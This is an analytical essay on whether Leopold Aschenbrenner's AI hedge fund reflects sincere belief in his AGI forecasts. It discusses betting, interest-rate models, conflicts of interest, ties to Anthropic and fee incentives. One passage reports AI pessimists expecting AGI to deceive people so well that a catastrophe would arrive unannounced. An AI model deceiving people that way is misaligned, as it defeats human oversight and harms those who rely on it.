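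Bryan Caplan has the best-known betting record in the group. In a post on Econlib (2013), he defended the view, which he shares with Tabarrok and Robin Hanson, that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. Another contributor to Econlib (2013) traced the habit to the economist Julian Simon, who won a famous wager on commodity prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich. The same post quotes Caplan's answer to a reader who wondered why people who favour betting don't bet more. He said that getting opponents to accept "is like pulling teeth".

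Caplan had won 14 out of 14 bets when he wrote on Econlib (2017) that we can learn a lot from a long betting record but usually little from a single bet. Someone who loses a bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 may only have been foolish to offer them. By this standard the fund is close to one very large bet, because so many of its positions rose and fell together.

Caplan has also considered whether an investment portfolio counts as a bet. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author on Marginal Revolution, had worried that a duty to bet would be a "tax upon ideas", and had asked whether commentators should publish their portfolios instead, since "Those portfolios are their real bets." Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that a portfolio bundles many questions together. Someone who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the reward for taking risk, all at once and only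 as they affect share prices. But he agreed that it is fair to ask about the portfolio of anyone who makes claims about markets. Aschenbrenner made such a claim when he wrote that hardly anyone was pricing in AI.

In a later post on Econlib, Caplan added that share prices may already reflect a forecast. He gave the example of someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%. If share prices already reflect that fall, he can fully believe his forecast and still have no reason to buy shares, but he has no excuse for refusing a direct bet on unemployment. Similarly, a person could sincerely expect AGI by 2027 and own no AI shares because he thinks their prices are about right. Buying them makes sense only if he also thinks other investors underestimate AI progress.

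### Cowen's challenge to the pessimists

Cowen has since demanded bets from people who fear AI. His Emergent Ventures programme gave Aschenbrenner a grant at 17. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen wrote that people who expect a catastrophe could short some markets or "go long volatility", by buying options that gain when prices swing widely. Many of the pessimists he debated at a conference in Berkeley insisted that the catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because AGI would be so good at deceiving people. Cowen answered that they were in effect predicting that their own arguments would never persuade even a few investors.

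Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. The writer Tom Chivers had said that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone. He thought shorting shares was a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen advised staying invested and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only in a severe fall. He thinks most of the bad scenarios include a frightening stage when the owner could cash in the options. The dispute is mainly about whether that stage would occur, since the puts are worthless to someone who expects no warning.

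I think Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gave the better account of how worried people invest. He had heard mostly bullish financial advice from people concerned about AI safety, such as "buy Nvidia", and some recommended call options on the whole stock market. They expect AI to transform the economy and think there is some chance that it will then kill everyone. The danger drives their views on policy, but the expected transformation matters more for their investments. Aschenbrenner's fund fits this description well.

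Cowen would still not be satisfied, because he dismisses long positions as "easy bets". A buyer who is totally wrong about AI can still expect a normal return for the risk he takes. In the formula, p equals q for a pretender who buys a fairly priced share, so pretending costs him nothing on average. Owning shares in Micron or Vistra is therefore a weak signal by itself, although concentrating a fund in such shares with borrowed money is a stronger one.

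Short positions would be stronger evidence of sincere belief by Cowen's standard. Goldman reports that the fund also bet against industries that AI could leave behind, but a Form 13F would not list those short sales. The filings do show the fund's large March 2026 puts on chip stocks, which might have reflected a change of mind or served as insurance.

### Short timelines and interest rates

A forecaster who expects AGI soon may be committed to thinking that almost every asset has the wrong price. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, and developed it in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, and a textbook formula for it:

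r = ρ + σg.

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate and g is the expected rate of economic growth. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they dislike having their consumption vary over time. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Expecting AGI should therefore raise real rates whether people think it will go well or badly. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

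At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and his co-authors built a fuller model that accounts for uncertainty about when transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive and whether it will be safe. In that model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the rate. Investors therefore either thought transformative AI was a long way off or had overlooked it.

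The three economists leaned towards trusting the market. They told readers who disagreed to bet on rising rates, for instance by shorting long-term government bonds, and asked whether those readers truly believed in short timelines or held "merely a belief in a belief". They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake. If rates rose by 3 percentage points, the $17 trillion of privately held US government bonds would lose about 12% of their value, or $2 trillion. The economists counted only the losses on bonds of more than ten years, which made up about half of that total.

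Aschenbrenner knew this argument well. He is the first person the authors thank, and he told Patel that "Some of our friends have a paper on this" before explaining the formula himself. He accepted that the bond bet would come, but put it after chips, memory and power in his sequence. That order is defensible because chip makers' shares can rise with their sales while most investors still think AGI is far off, whereas the bond bet pays off only when investors change their minds or AI companies borrow enough to push up rates.

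The authors also warned that prices might first move against an investor and force them out before the market corrected. Something very similar happened to the fund in July 2026, but with shares rather than bonds.

Real rates have risen since 2023. By August 2026 the 30-year rate was above 3%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). By the paper's rule of thumb, a rise of 1.4 points would cut the price of a long-dated inflation-linked bond fund by about 28%, so the trade would have made money before costs. But AI explains only part of the increase. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by governments as well as by AI companies. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News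 International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Even the full 1.4 points would be about a tenth of the rise the model required for a 50% chance by 2027.

Later research has weakened the argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks, although the simple formula suggests they should rise on good news about AI. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for AGI. Investors do seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what readers of Chow and colleagues would expect.

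Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of several explanations is right. Investors may expect lower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Or AI may enrich the people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with different kinds of investors in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero.

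Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use corporate spending as evidence of belief instead. Five large technology companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. AI-sector productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment projected for 2027. In their model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because uncertainty about the future raises demand for safe assets.

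If that is right, low rates in 2023 did not prove that investors had dismissed AGI, and a person with short timelines who did not trade bonds was not being insincere. Spending is also an imperfect sign of belief. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes the companies' spending as "skin in the game" but notes that they may be spending because they fear a rival will reach AGI first.

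### Money for influence

Aschenbrenner told Patel that capital would matter even more after AGI than before it. That would be a reason to invest for people who expect AGI to end the world or make everyone rich, and who might otherwise see little use for the money. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) explores a similar idea in a model where households receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth, which gives them a reason to build up wealth before AGI. Running a hedge fund is a sensible way to spend the last years before AGI for someone who believes this, but it looks the same from outside as running one only because it is lucrative.

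The money could also do good in the meantime. Chow and colleagues urged people with short timelines to consider what they could do with their profits, and suggested that philanthropists borrow at low rates to fund AI safety work immediately. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, has long admired people who earn money to give it away. Aschenbrenner co-founded the movement's group at Columbia, but he did not mention donations when he explained the firm to Patel. A former strategist in the movement told Goldman that the usual defence is weaker for a fund of this size, because "you're meaningfully providing capital" to the AI build-out.

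Douglas defends the fund by arguing that it gets people in finance to listen to Aschenbrenner. But that influence could also tempt someone who doesn't believe their own forecasts to invest, so the more influence a fund brings, the less its existence proves about its founder's beliefs.

### Sincere and still wrong

I find it hard to conclude from the record that Aschenbrenner was pretending. He had worked on the subject before he had a fund, he bought during the DeepSeek fall, and he kept enough at risk to lose two thirds of the fund in a month. But some former colleagues doubt his sincerity about the danger he described in the essays. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that either Aschenbrenner no longer thinks existential risk "is a big deal or he is arguably being disingenuous". His bet on AI growth is not evidence against this, because it pays off if AI spreads quickly, whether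 or not it is safe.

Sincerity also does not make a forecast accurate. Duncan, who had money in the fund, conceded that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 assessment of the essays, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, though he was presumably just as sincere about both. The fund could back his views on electricity by buying Vistra, but no share pays out if the government takes over the AI companies, so many of his predictions never had money behind them.

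A stake can also change what its owner believes. Aschenbrenner published the essays before the main fund took investors' money, so the stake cannot explain his original forecast, but it could affect how he reads later evidence. Someone with most of his wealth in AI shares has a reason to find bad news about AI unconvincing, perhaps without noticing that he is doing so. The purchase during the DeepSeek fall could reflect clear judgement based on careful research, or a wish to protect an idea he was already committed to. Prices recovered, which favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

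Trading discourages this kind of self-deception because a manager who ignores bad news loses money. Aschenbrenner therefore has a strong reason to keep his private view accurate, and he has reversed a position before, selling the fund's Broadcom shares in 2025 and buying put options on the company instead. He has much less reason to tell the public when his view changes, at least until he has finished trading on it.

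## The case that investing creates a conflict of interest

In 2012 Margaret Sullivan objected to a $1,000 charity bet that Nate Silver had offered on the presidential election. In late October Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman with a morning show on the cable channel MSNBC, had complained on air about Silver's forecast, which gave Barack Obama roughly a three-in-four chance of re-election. Scarborough thought the race was a toss-up, and called people who disagreed ideologues and jokes. On 1 November Silver, whose blog ran on the New York Times website, answered on Twitter, "If you think it's a toss-up, let's bet." Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would give the same amount if Mitt Romney won.

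The bet favored Silver if his view of the race was right. At odds of four to one on Obama, Silver would pay $200 on average and Scarborough $800. If the race was a toss-up, as Scarborough held, the bet was fair, and each would pay $500 on average.

Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor (its in-house critic), wrote the same day that the offer was a bad idea. She thought it would help critics who already portrayed Silver as a partisan trying to sway the election. She also thought it was wrong for a Times journalist, and readers saw Silver as one even though he was not on the regular staff. Silver told her that he wanted Scarborough to put some integrity behind the attacks, and that he had nothing to gain because the money was for charity.

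Obama's win five days later didn't settle the argument. Sullivan was worried about how readers should take a forecast from someone who has picked a side, and they have that problem whether he wins or loses the bet. Tabarrok replied that the offer made Silver more believable, but this concerns his sincerity and doesn't address her worry. If offering to bet $1,000 for the Red Cross was too much for a forecaster at the Times, running a hedge fund that keeps part of the profit is far more objectionable.

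Aschenbrenner's critics have more specific complaints, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. They say that the fund gives him a reason to exaggerate, that he urged policies that would enrich its investors, that he is contributing to a dangerous race, and that he is too close to the companies he writes about.

### Selling a fund with a forecast

Fund managers need other people's money, and cautious forecasts rarely attract it. At the standard 2% annual fee, an extra $1 billion from investors brings the manager $20 million a year whether or not the forecast comes true. A manager who thinks the chance of AGI by 2027 is somewhere between 30% and 60% can make a much better pitch, without lying, by writing as though it were 60%.

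Former colleagues made this complaint even when they liked Aschenbrenner's argument. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agree with him but disapprove of "raising money based off AGI hype, even if the hype is justified." Another said that "even if the details were wrong, the timing was perfect," and that he had a gift for telling powerful people what suited the mood of the moment.

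Members of the Effective Altruism Forum were arguing about the possible conflict of interest within two weeks of the essays' release. On 17 June 2024, ChanaMessinger (2024) wrote that "the hedge fund idea makes me nervous", but warned that the post might be quite wrong. Aaron Scher replied that it was suspicious to tell people AGI is coming soon while starting a firm that gains when they believe it. He called this "clearly a case of conflicting interests" and a warning flag, though not necessarily a bad thing.

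In the same thread, Martin Vlach raised the possibility that a fund's manager might leave out key details, or play down technologies the fund could not get a stake in, because its best ideas are worth most while nobody else has them. Readers would find these omissions harder to notice than exaggerated claims, which they can check.

Aschenbrenner's letter to investors of 24 November 2026 is a good place to look for slant, because he wrote it just after heavy losses. In more than 160 pages, he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and wrote that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). In 2024 he had expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, so his timeline became more exciting just when his investors had most reason to leave.

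According to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $1 trillion in annualised revenue by the end of 2027, for which their revenue would have to rise about sevenfold in roughly a year. Professional investors mostly expect Anthropic to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion by then.

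He supported the $1 trillion figure in two ways. It would be about 3% of the roughly $30 trillion the world pays white-collar workers each year, or it could come from 50,000 business customers spending $20 million each. His simplest curve gave $6.3 trillion, and a version allowing for slow corporate adoption gave about $2 trillion. The $1 trillion figure looks cautious compared with those results, but they came from curves he drew himself.

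Some facts count in his favour. He noted in the letter that the curve behind the Claude forecast was assumed rather than fitted to data, which someone selling the fund might have left out. The fund is not taking new money for now. He sent the letter to people who had already invested, and a stock analyst posted it online in full. But existing investors can ask for their money back, and five days before the letter's date Hedgeweek reported that he was considering a new capital raise in 2027.

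Aschenbrenner also had reasons for a shorter timeline that were unrelated to fundraising. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that the evaluation group METR, using Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Aschenbrenner's own model projects that 2027 will bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three.

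Aschenbrenner's fund gives him a real incentive to make bold forecasts, but nobody can say how much it changed what he wrote, because we can't see the letter he would have written without it. It makes sense to discount the parts that rest on his judgement, such as the Claude curve, more heavily than the parts that rest on other people's measurements. בליזובסקי (2026) took a similar approach in *מכתב שדלף צופה קפיצת ענק בבינה המלאכותית ב־2027* for the Israeli science site Hayadan, comparing the forecasts with official data under a headline that warned of Aschenbrenner's clear financial interest.

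### Policies that would pay

Goldman compares the essays to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan alerted Washington to the Soviet threat. She thinks Aschenbrenner wanted to wake up the American elite in the same way. Unlike Kennan, Aschenbrenner was also writing for investors. In March 2026, Fortune described his message as one that both governments and investors needed to hear.

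If officials took his advice to treat AI as a national project, loosen permitting rules and power data centres with natural gas, investors who had bought chip and power shares on his forecast would make money. Bloom Energy, for example, makes fuel cells that mostly run on natural gas, and the fund reported holding $875.5 million of Bloom shares at the end of 2025. A rule change that raised Bloom's share price by 10% would have been worth about $88 million to the fund.

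The match between portfolio and policy is weak evidence that one corrupted the other, though it looks bad. A person who sincerely expects a huge build-out will want the government to prepare for it and will also want to own shares in the suppliers. A doctor who believes in a vaccine might likewise recommend it and buy the manufacturer's shares, though her patients would still want to know that she owned them.

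Some of his advice also runs against the fund's interests. He expected the government to take over AGI development eventually and thought it should. A takeover could be very bad for the owners of a private AI company, and the fund became a part-owner of Anthropic in February 2025. He wrote the essays before then, so the recommendation cost him nothing at the time, though it could cost him a lot now. If he has gone quiet on nationalisation since the fund bought the shares, or does so later, that would be much better evidence for the critics than anything he wrote in 2024.

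### A race that feeds itself

The angriest criticism of Aschenbrenner comes from his former circle, people who fear that AI could kill everyone. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some of them "basically think he sold out". They felt he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former effective altruism strategist said many in the movement were annoyed with him for promoting a "race to AGI" that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy."

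An example with invented numbers shows how a prophecy like this could fulfil itself. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. At 70%, American officials hold back (2.8 against 2.7). If an essay persuades them that the probability is 60%, they race (2.4 against 2.6). China then has good reason to race too, and each country gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had.

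The argument fails if racing alone is worth 5, because racing is then the better choice for any value of p, and officials only learn from an essay about the race what situation they face. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether cooperation with China was ever possible. ChanaMessinger thought it might have been, and pointed out that no Chinese counterpart to the essays had appeared. The post argued that going first in such a game guarantees that somebody plays it.

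Critics sometimes overlook how careful Aschenbrenner's position is. ChanaMessinger quotes a clarification by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that Aschenbrenner thinks a close race is likely to end badly. He wants strong security to protect an American lead, so that the leader has time to be careful and can negotiate from strength. ChanaMessinger became less worried after reading this, but still thought that losing the lead would leave the United States in the close race Aschenbrenner wants to avoid.

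Readers in government may not be so careful either. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, admired the essays but worried that they had reached Washington when people who want AI developed as fast as possible were gaining power. Even if Aschenbrenner does not believe in speed at all costs, Aaronson told Goldman, "his essay will be used by people who do."

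The essays could have fed an AI race even if Aschenbrenner had never started a fund, and ChanaMessinger conceded that most of the impact would probably come from the ideas. But the fund makes it harder for him to change his mind. If he came to believe that the United States should slow down, he would be arguing against his own investors' interests.

Whether the fund's money speeds up AI is a separate question. Hauke Hillebrandt replied to ChanaMessinger that buying shares in a big listed company does very little to speed up AI, because the money goes to whoever sold the shares and even a large fund would hardly move the price of Google. Hillebrandt thought a venture fund helping to launch "the next, say, Anthropic" would be different.

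That was a good defence in June 2024, but it no longer fits what the fund does. Eight months later, the fund bought into Anthropic in a round that raised $3.5 billion for the company. Even if the fund bought its whole stake then, it supplied less than a tenth of the round, and another investor would probably have taken its place. Its backing for startups is harder to dismiss. Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* lists MatX and Fluidstack among the fund's venture investments. The fund has also put $500 million into the chip-making startup Source Foundry, and that much money could easily decide how fast a young company grows.

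Hillebrandt also mentioned "mission hedging", which means investing in the thing one fears so that there is more money to fight it if it grows. A person worried about AI would own AI shares, and if AI advanced alarmingly fast, the profits would pay for safety work. The idea only works if the profits go to the cause, and Aschenbrenner has not publicly promised that. Scher thought the good uses that people in the thread suggested for the fund would be more convincing if Aschenbrenner had called them part of the plan.

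Whether Aschenbrenner is a hypocrite depends partly on how dangerous he thinks AI is. Siebe Rozendal recalled in the thread that Aschenbrenner had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 5% in a 2023 post. Someone who believes that can expect AI to go well and still want a lot of safety research. Most of the people who feel betrayed think the risk is higher. But even 5% is a high risk of existential catastrophe, and Scher reasonably asks why anyone who believed it would start a hedge fund.

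### Ties to Anthropic and the other labs

Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The post is unusually senior. Amodei told Bloomberg that his chief of staff is his only direct report, according to AI Directory; the rest of the executive team reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Balwit and Aschenbrenner worked together on the small team at the FTX Future Fund. Goldman reported their engagement in October 2025, and Roytburg reported that they were marrying in Carmel, California, on the first weekend of August 2026.

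According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is also the fund's largest private investment, with a stake worth an estimated $5 billion before the company's listing, up about 14.8-fold since early 2025. So Aschenbrenner forecasts the success of a company that his fund partly owns and where his wife works beside the chief executive.

Aschenbrenner's other ties are typical of a small industry. Sholto Douglas, the former housemate who defended the fund to Goldman, works at Anthropic and discussed the essays with him. Aschenbrenner has hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of his first backers now hold senior AI jobs at Meta.

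Ties like these could matter through loyalty and through access to information. People tend to think well of companies where their friends and family work. Someone in Balwit's position could also learn of a new model or a large order for computing power before the public does, and such news can move the shares of chip makers and cloud companies as well as Anthropic's own. Firms usually manage this with information barriers, which keep confidential facts away from the people who trade, or with recusal, where the person with the conflict steps aside from a decision. American insider-trading rules generally presume that spouses owe each other a duty of confidence, so trading on a secret learned from a husband or wife can be illegal.

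Nobody has publicly alleged that Balwit passed on confidential information, or that either of them did anything wrong on this point. Neither the fund nor Anthropic is known to have publicly described an information barrier or a recusal, and neither responded when Fortune asked for comment on the wedding story. Safeguards may still exist, since US law requires a registered investment adviser like Aschenbrenner's firm to have written policies against the misuse of inside information, and firms seldom publish the details. Anthropic's listing documents may not reveal much either. The rules on related-party dealings cover directors, executive officers, their close relatives and holders of more than 5% of the shares. The fund owns at most about 0.5%, and a chief of staff often does not count as an executive officer.

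In a separate matter, the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed banks in August 2026 for information related to the fund's trading, according to Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026). A subpoena is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

A former OpenAI colleague told Goldman in 2025 that they would not invest with someone so young without "really strong governance in place". The firm has since hired a chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe. Aschenbrenner listed her in the November letter among 20 people who joined in 2026. A short public note from her on how the firm handles Anthropic would take little effort and would answer most of this complaint.

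Close ties to AI labs can make a forecast better as well as more biased. ChanaMessinger listed Aschenbrenner's connections among the possible benefits of the fund, since they might help him understand where AI is going. In the letter he cited detailed figures from inside the labs, such as AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation doing eight working days of work for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. AI companies publish some figures like these, so citing them doesn't show that he had a private source.

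### What his defenders can answer

Aschenbrenner declined to comment for Goldman's article, so the replies come mostly from other people and from the record. The easiest reply is that he never hid the firm. He named it and its backers on the essay site and on his personal website, where The Information found them, according to a passage Caruso quotes. This is a good answer to the charge of concealment, although a reader of the introduction would have missed the notice. It does not answer Sullivan, who already knew about Silver's offer because Silver had made it publicly.

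A better reply is that he held these views before he had anything to sell. A former OpenAI employee remembered him giving a company-wide talk that previewed the themes of the essays. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the ideas were already "common wisdom" inside the leading labs and that he had packaged them well. If so, he did not invent the forecast to raise money. He could still have tailored the presentation to investors, since he registered the firm about a month before he published.

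He also gave up money at least once. ChanaMessinger and Scher both credit him with refusing to sign a non-disclosure agreement when he left OpenAI, which cost him his equity in the company. Scher was unsure how much weight to give this. But the refusal suggests that in 2024 he valued being able to speak freely more than a large and fairly safe payment, which counts against the idea that he would say anything for money.

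The broadest reply is that everyone else in the argument has interests too. Researchers at AI companies usually hold shares in their employers, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. Critics funded by AI safety grants would have trouble raising money if the danger seemed remote. A rule that only disinterested people may forecast AI would leave very few forecasters, and most of them would know less.

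This is true, but readers can allow for some interests more easily than others. A reader who knows that someone works at Anthropic, or for a charity that warns about AI, can guess which way that person might lean, and the guess will still hold next year. A hedge fund can reverse its positions in an afternoon. In March 2026 the largest positions Situational Awareness reported were puts on chip shares, and three months later they were shares in two makers of memory chips. Someone who read Aschenbrenner's views on chips that spring would have known that he had a financial stake in the subject, but not whether he would profit from chip shares rising or falling.

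## How much of the risk is the author's own

Aschenbrenner's stake is evidence of his beliefs only to the extent that he can lose money himself. Most of the money in the fund belongs to other people.

### "Almost all of his net worth"

A spokesperson told Goldman in October 2025 that Aschenbrenner "has almost all of his net worth invested in the fund" but gave no dollar figure. Fortune repeated the statement in March 2026.

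The statement indicates how much a loss would hurt him, but not how much of the fund's risk he carries. The best source for that is the firm's March 2026 Form ADV. According to kiankyars, the form shows that the firm and people connected with it owned about 4% of the fund, and clients owned the rest. Four percent of the $9.28 billion in assets on the form would be $371 million, but the insiders' real stake was smaller because those assets include some bought with borrowed money. Part of that stake may belong to Shulman and other colleagues.

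Aschenbrenner probably had little money of his own when he started the fund. He had spent about a year at OpenAI and less than that at the FTX Future Fund, and the OpenAI equity he gave up was worth about $1 million, according to Valyu. *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* (胡, 2026) reports that the fund had returned 1,551% after fees since launch, citing Aschenbrenner's letter of 24 July. Most of that return came in 2026, so $1 million invested at launch would have grown to only about $3 million by the end of 2025, less than 1% of $371 million.

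The insiders' stake therefore probably consists mostly of performance fees that they left in the fund. The Collison brothers put in $225 million in 2024, according to Valyu. If that money was there for all of 2025, when the fund roughly tripled, a 20% performance fee on it would have come to about $110 million. (Early backers often negotiate lower fees.)

If Aschenbrenner's stake in the fund is mostly fees he earned from running it, he never risked a fortune made elsewhere. But he could have withdrawn the fees and been rich for life whatever happened to AI, and he would have been tempted to do so if he thought his forecast was merely good marketing. Leaving them in is better evidence that he believes the forecast than whatever he invested at the start, though clients expect managers to keep money in their own funds and might have objected to a large withdrawal.

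His own money was also subject to the fund's 65% loss in the third quarter of 2026. Even after that loss, each dollar invested at launch was worth about $5.80, and the fund was still up for the year. Unless he added money in the spring or summer, he lost paper gains that were only a few months old. He could easily have lost much more, since the fund came close to collapse.

### What the manager earns and loses

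The fund's fee rates are not public. FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP* lists a percentage of assets plus performance-based fees, without numbers. TrueAdvisor's *Situational Awareness LP* gives no fee details and refers readers to the firm's brochure on the SEC's website. SEC rules let an adviser omit its fee schedule from a brochure that goes only to very wealthy investors. The figures below use the textbook 2% of assets and 20% of profits, only as an illustration.

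PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that many clients agreed to lock up their money for years. This suggests that they trusted him, but it also lets him keep collecting the annual fee from them after a bad year.

If the fund gains 50% on $1 billion of outside money, the profit is $500 million and the manager's performance fee is $100 million. If it loses 50%, the clients lose $500 million and he earns no performance fee, but he doesn't have to pay anything back. He collects the 2% management fee, or $20 million, either way. The performance fee works like a free call option, and options are worth more when prices swing more widely. If gains and losses are equally likely, his performance fee averages $20 million when the fund moves 20% either way and $50 million when it moves 50%, though the larger swings leave his clients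 worse off on average after fees.

Adding his own money gives him something to lose. The table leaves out the 2% fee and assumes he pays no fees on his own investment.

| His own money, beside $1 billion from clients | If the fund gains 50% | If the fund loses 50% | Chance of a gain at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +$100 million | 0 | any chance at all |
| $42 million (4% of the fund) | +$121 million | −$21 million | 15% |
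| $200 million (17%) | +$200 million | −$100 million | 33% |
| $430 million (30%) | +$315 million | −$215 million | 41% |
| $1 billion (50%) | +$600 million | −$500 million | 45% |

The clients gain $400 million after the fee or lose $500 million, so they need a 56% chance of success to break even. A manager who owns 4% of the fund profits on average if that chance is above 15%. A bet with a chance of success between 15% and 56% would therefore make him money on average while losing money for his clients.

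The table counts a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained, which is unrealistic for someone with nearly everything he owns in one fund. Economists often assume instead that halving a person's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Under that assumption, if the $42 million is all the manager has, he needs a 34% chance of success, rather than 15%, for the bet to be worthwhile. The spokesperson's statement therefore matters, but the manager would still be willing to take bets that his clients should refuse.

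He would also lose future fees. Investors had roughly $30 billion in the fund at the end of June and about $10 billion after July. A 2% annual fee on those sums would fall from about $600 million to $200 million. Aschenbrenner owns at least half of the business, so he has its value to protect as well as his savings.

### After a 65% loss

Most hedge funds have a high-water mark, a rule that clients pay performance fees only on profits above the highest value at which they have already paid them. Without the rule, a manager could turn a client's $100 into $35, bring it back to $100 and charge 20% of the $65 gain, or $13. With the rule, the manager earns no performance fee until the $35 grows past $100, which takes a gain of about 186%.

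Whether Aschenbrenner is in that position depends on terms the fund hasn't published. Managers commonly settle performance fees and set the mark at the end of the year. On that basis, clients who joined by the start of 2026 were 88.5% above their mark in September and would owe a fee for the year if the gain lasted. A client who joined at the start of July would need the full 186% gain to get back to their mark, and one who joined at the start of June would need about 96%.

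How much the July crash cost him would also depend on when his fee was settled. On $100 invested in January, a 20% performance fee would have reached about $110 by the end of June, when the client was up 439%, and shrunk to about $22 by the end of September. A manager paid in June would keep the difference that one paid in December would lose. Under year-end terms, a loss that follows a large gain in the same year is therefore very expensive for the manager, which makes the fee less of a free option than it looked in January.

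A manager far below the high-water mark earns no performance fee on small gains, so he may be tempted to gamble, or to close the fund and start another. New clients are more attractive to him than old ones because their mark is the price at which they join. Hedgeweek's account of the possible relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", does not suggest that Aschenbrenner plans to reset existing clients' marks, but he would earn performance fees on any new money from its first dollar of profit.

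### Research on managers' own money

In *Role of Managerial Incentives and Discretion in Hedge Fund Performance*, Vikas Agarwal, Naveen Daniel and Narayan Naik (2009) studied more than 7,000 hedge funds from 1994 to 2002. Funds performed better when managers owned more of them, when they had high-water marks and when clients had to commit their money for longer. The performance fee percentage made no difference by itself. The researchers could not observe managers' stakes, so they estimated them by assuming that managers reinvested all their fees, which means a large estimated stake partly reflects past success.

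Arpit Gupta and Kunal Sachdeva (2019) avoided this problem in *Skin or Skim?* by using the insider ownership that funds report on Form ADV, the source of the 4% figure for Situational Awareness. They also found higher risk-adjusted returns in funds where insiders owned more. They attribute this to managers keeping funds small when much of the money is their own, because good trades run out as a fund grows. Situational Awareness, by contrast, took in hundreds of millions of dollars of new outside money between September 2025 and March 2026.

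Ajay Khorana, Henri Servaes and Lei Wedge (2007) found in *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance* that a mutual fund's annual return was about 0.03 percentage points higher for every 0.01% of the fund that its manager owned. At that rate, a 4% stake would add 12 points a year, which is hard to believe. The stakes in their sample were mostly tiny, so the result is weak evidence about a hedge fund whose manager owns 4%.

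None of these studies proves that owning a stake makes a manager better at the job. Managers may invest more of their own money when they expect to do well. That would be a problem for an investor choosing a fund, but it would support the case that managers are sincere, which requires only that their stakes reflect their private expectations.

*Incentives and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds* (Kouwenberg and Ziemba, 2007) models a manager who feels losses more sharply than gains. Higher performance fees led him to take more risk, and his own money greatly reduced that effect only when it made up at least 30% of the fund. The insiders at Situational Awareness had about 4%, far below that level. *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) found that funds were less likely to raise their risk after poor results if they had a high-water mark or if the manager had personal capital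 in them. This is mildly reassuring about what Aschenbrenner will do next.

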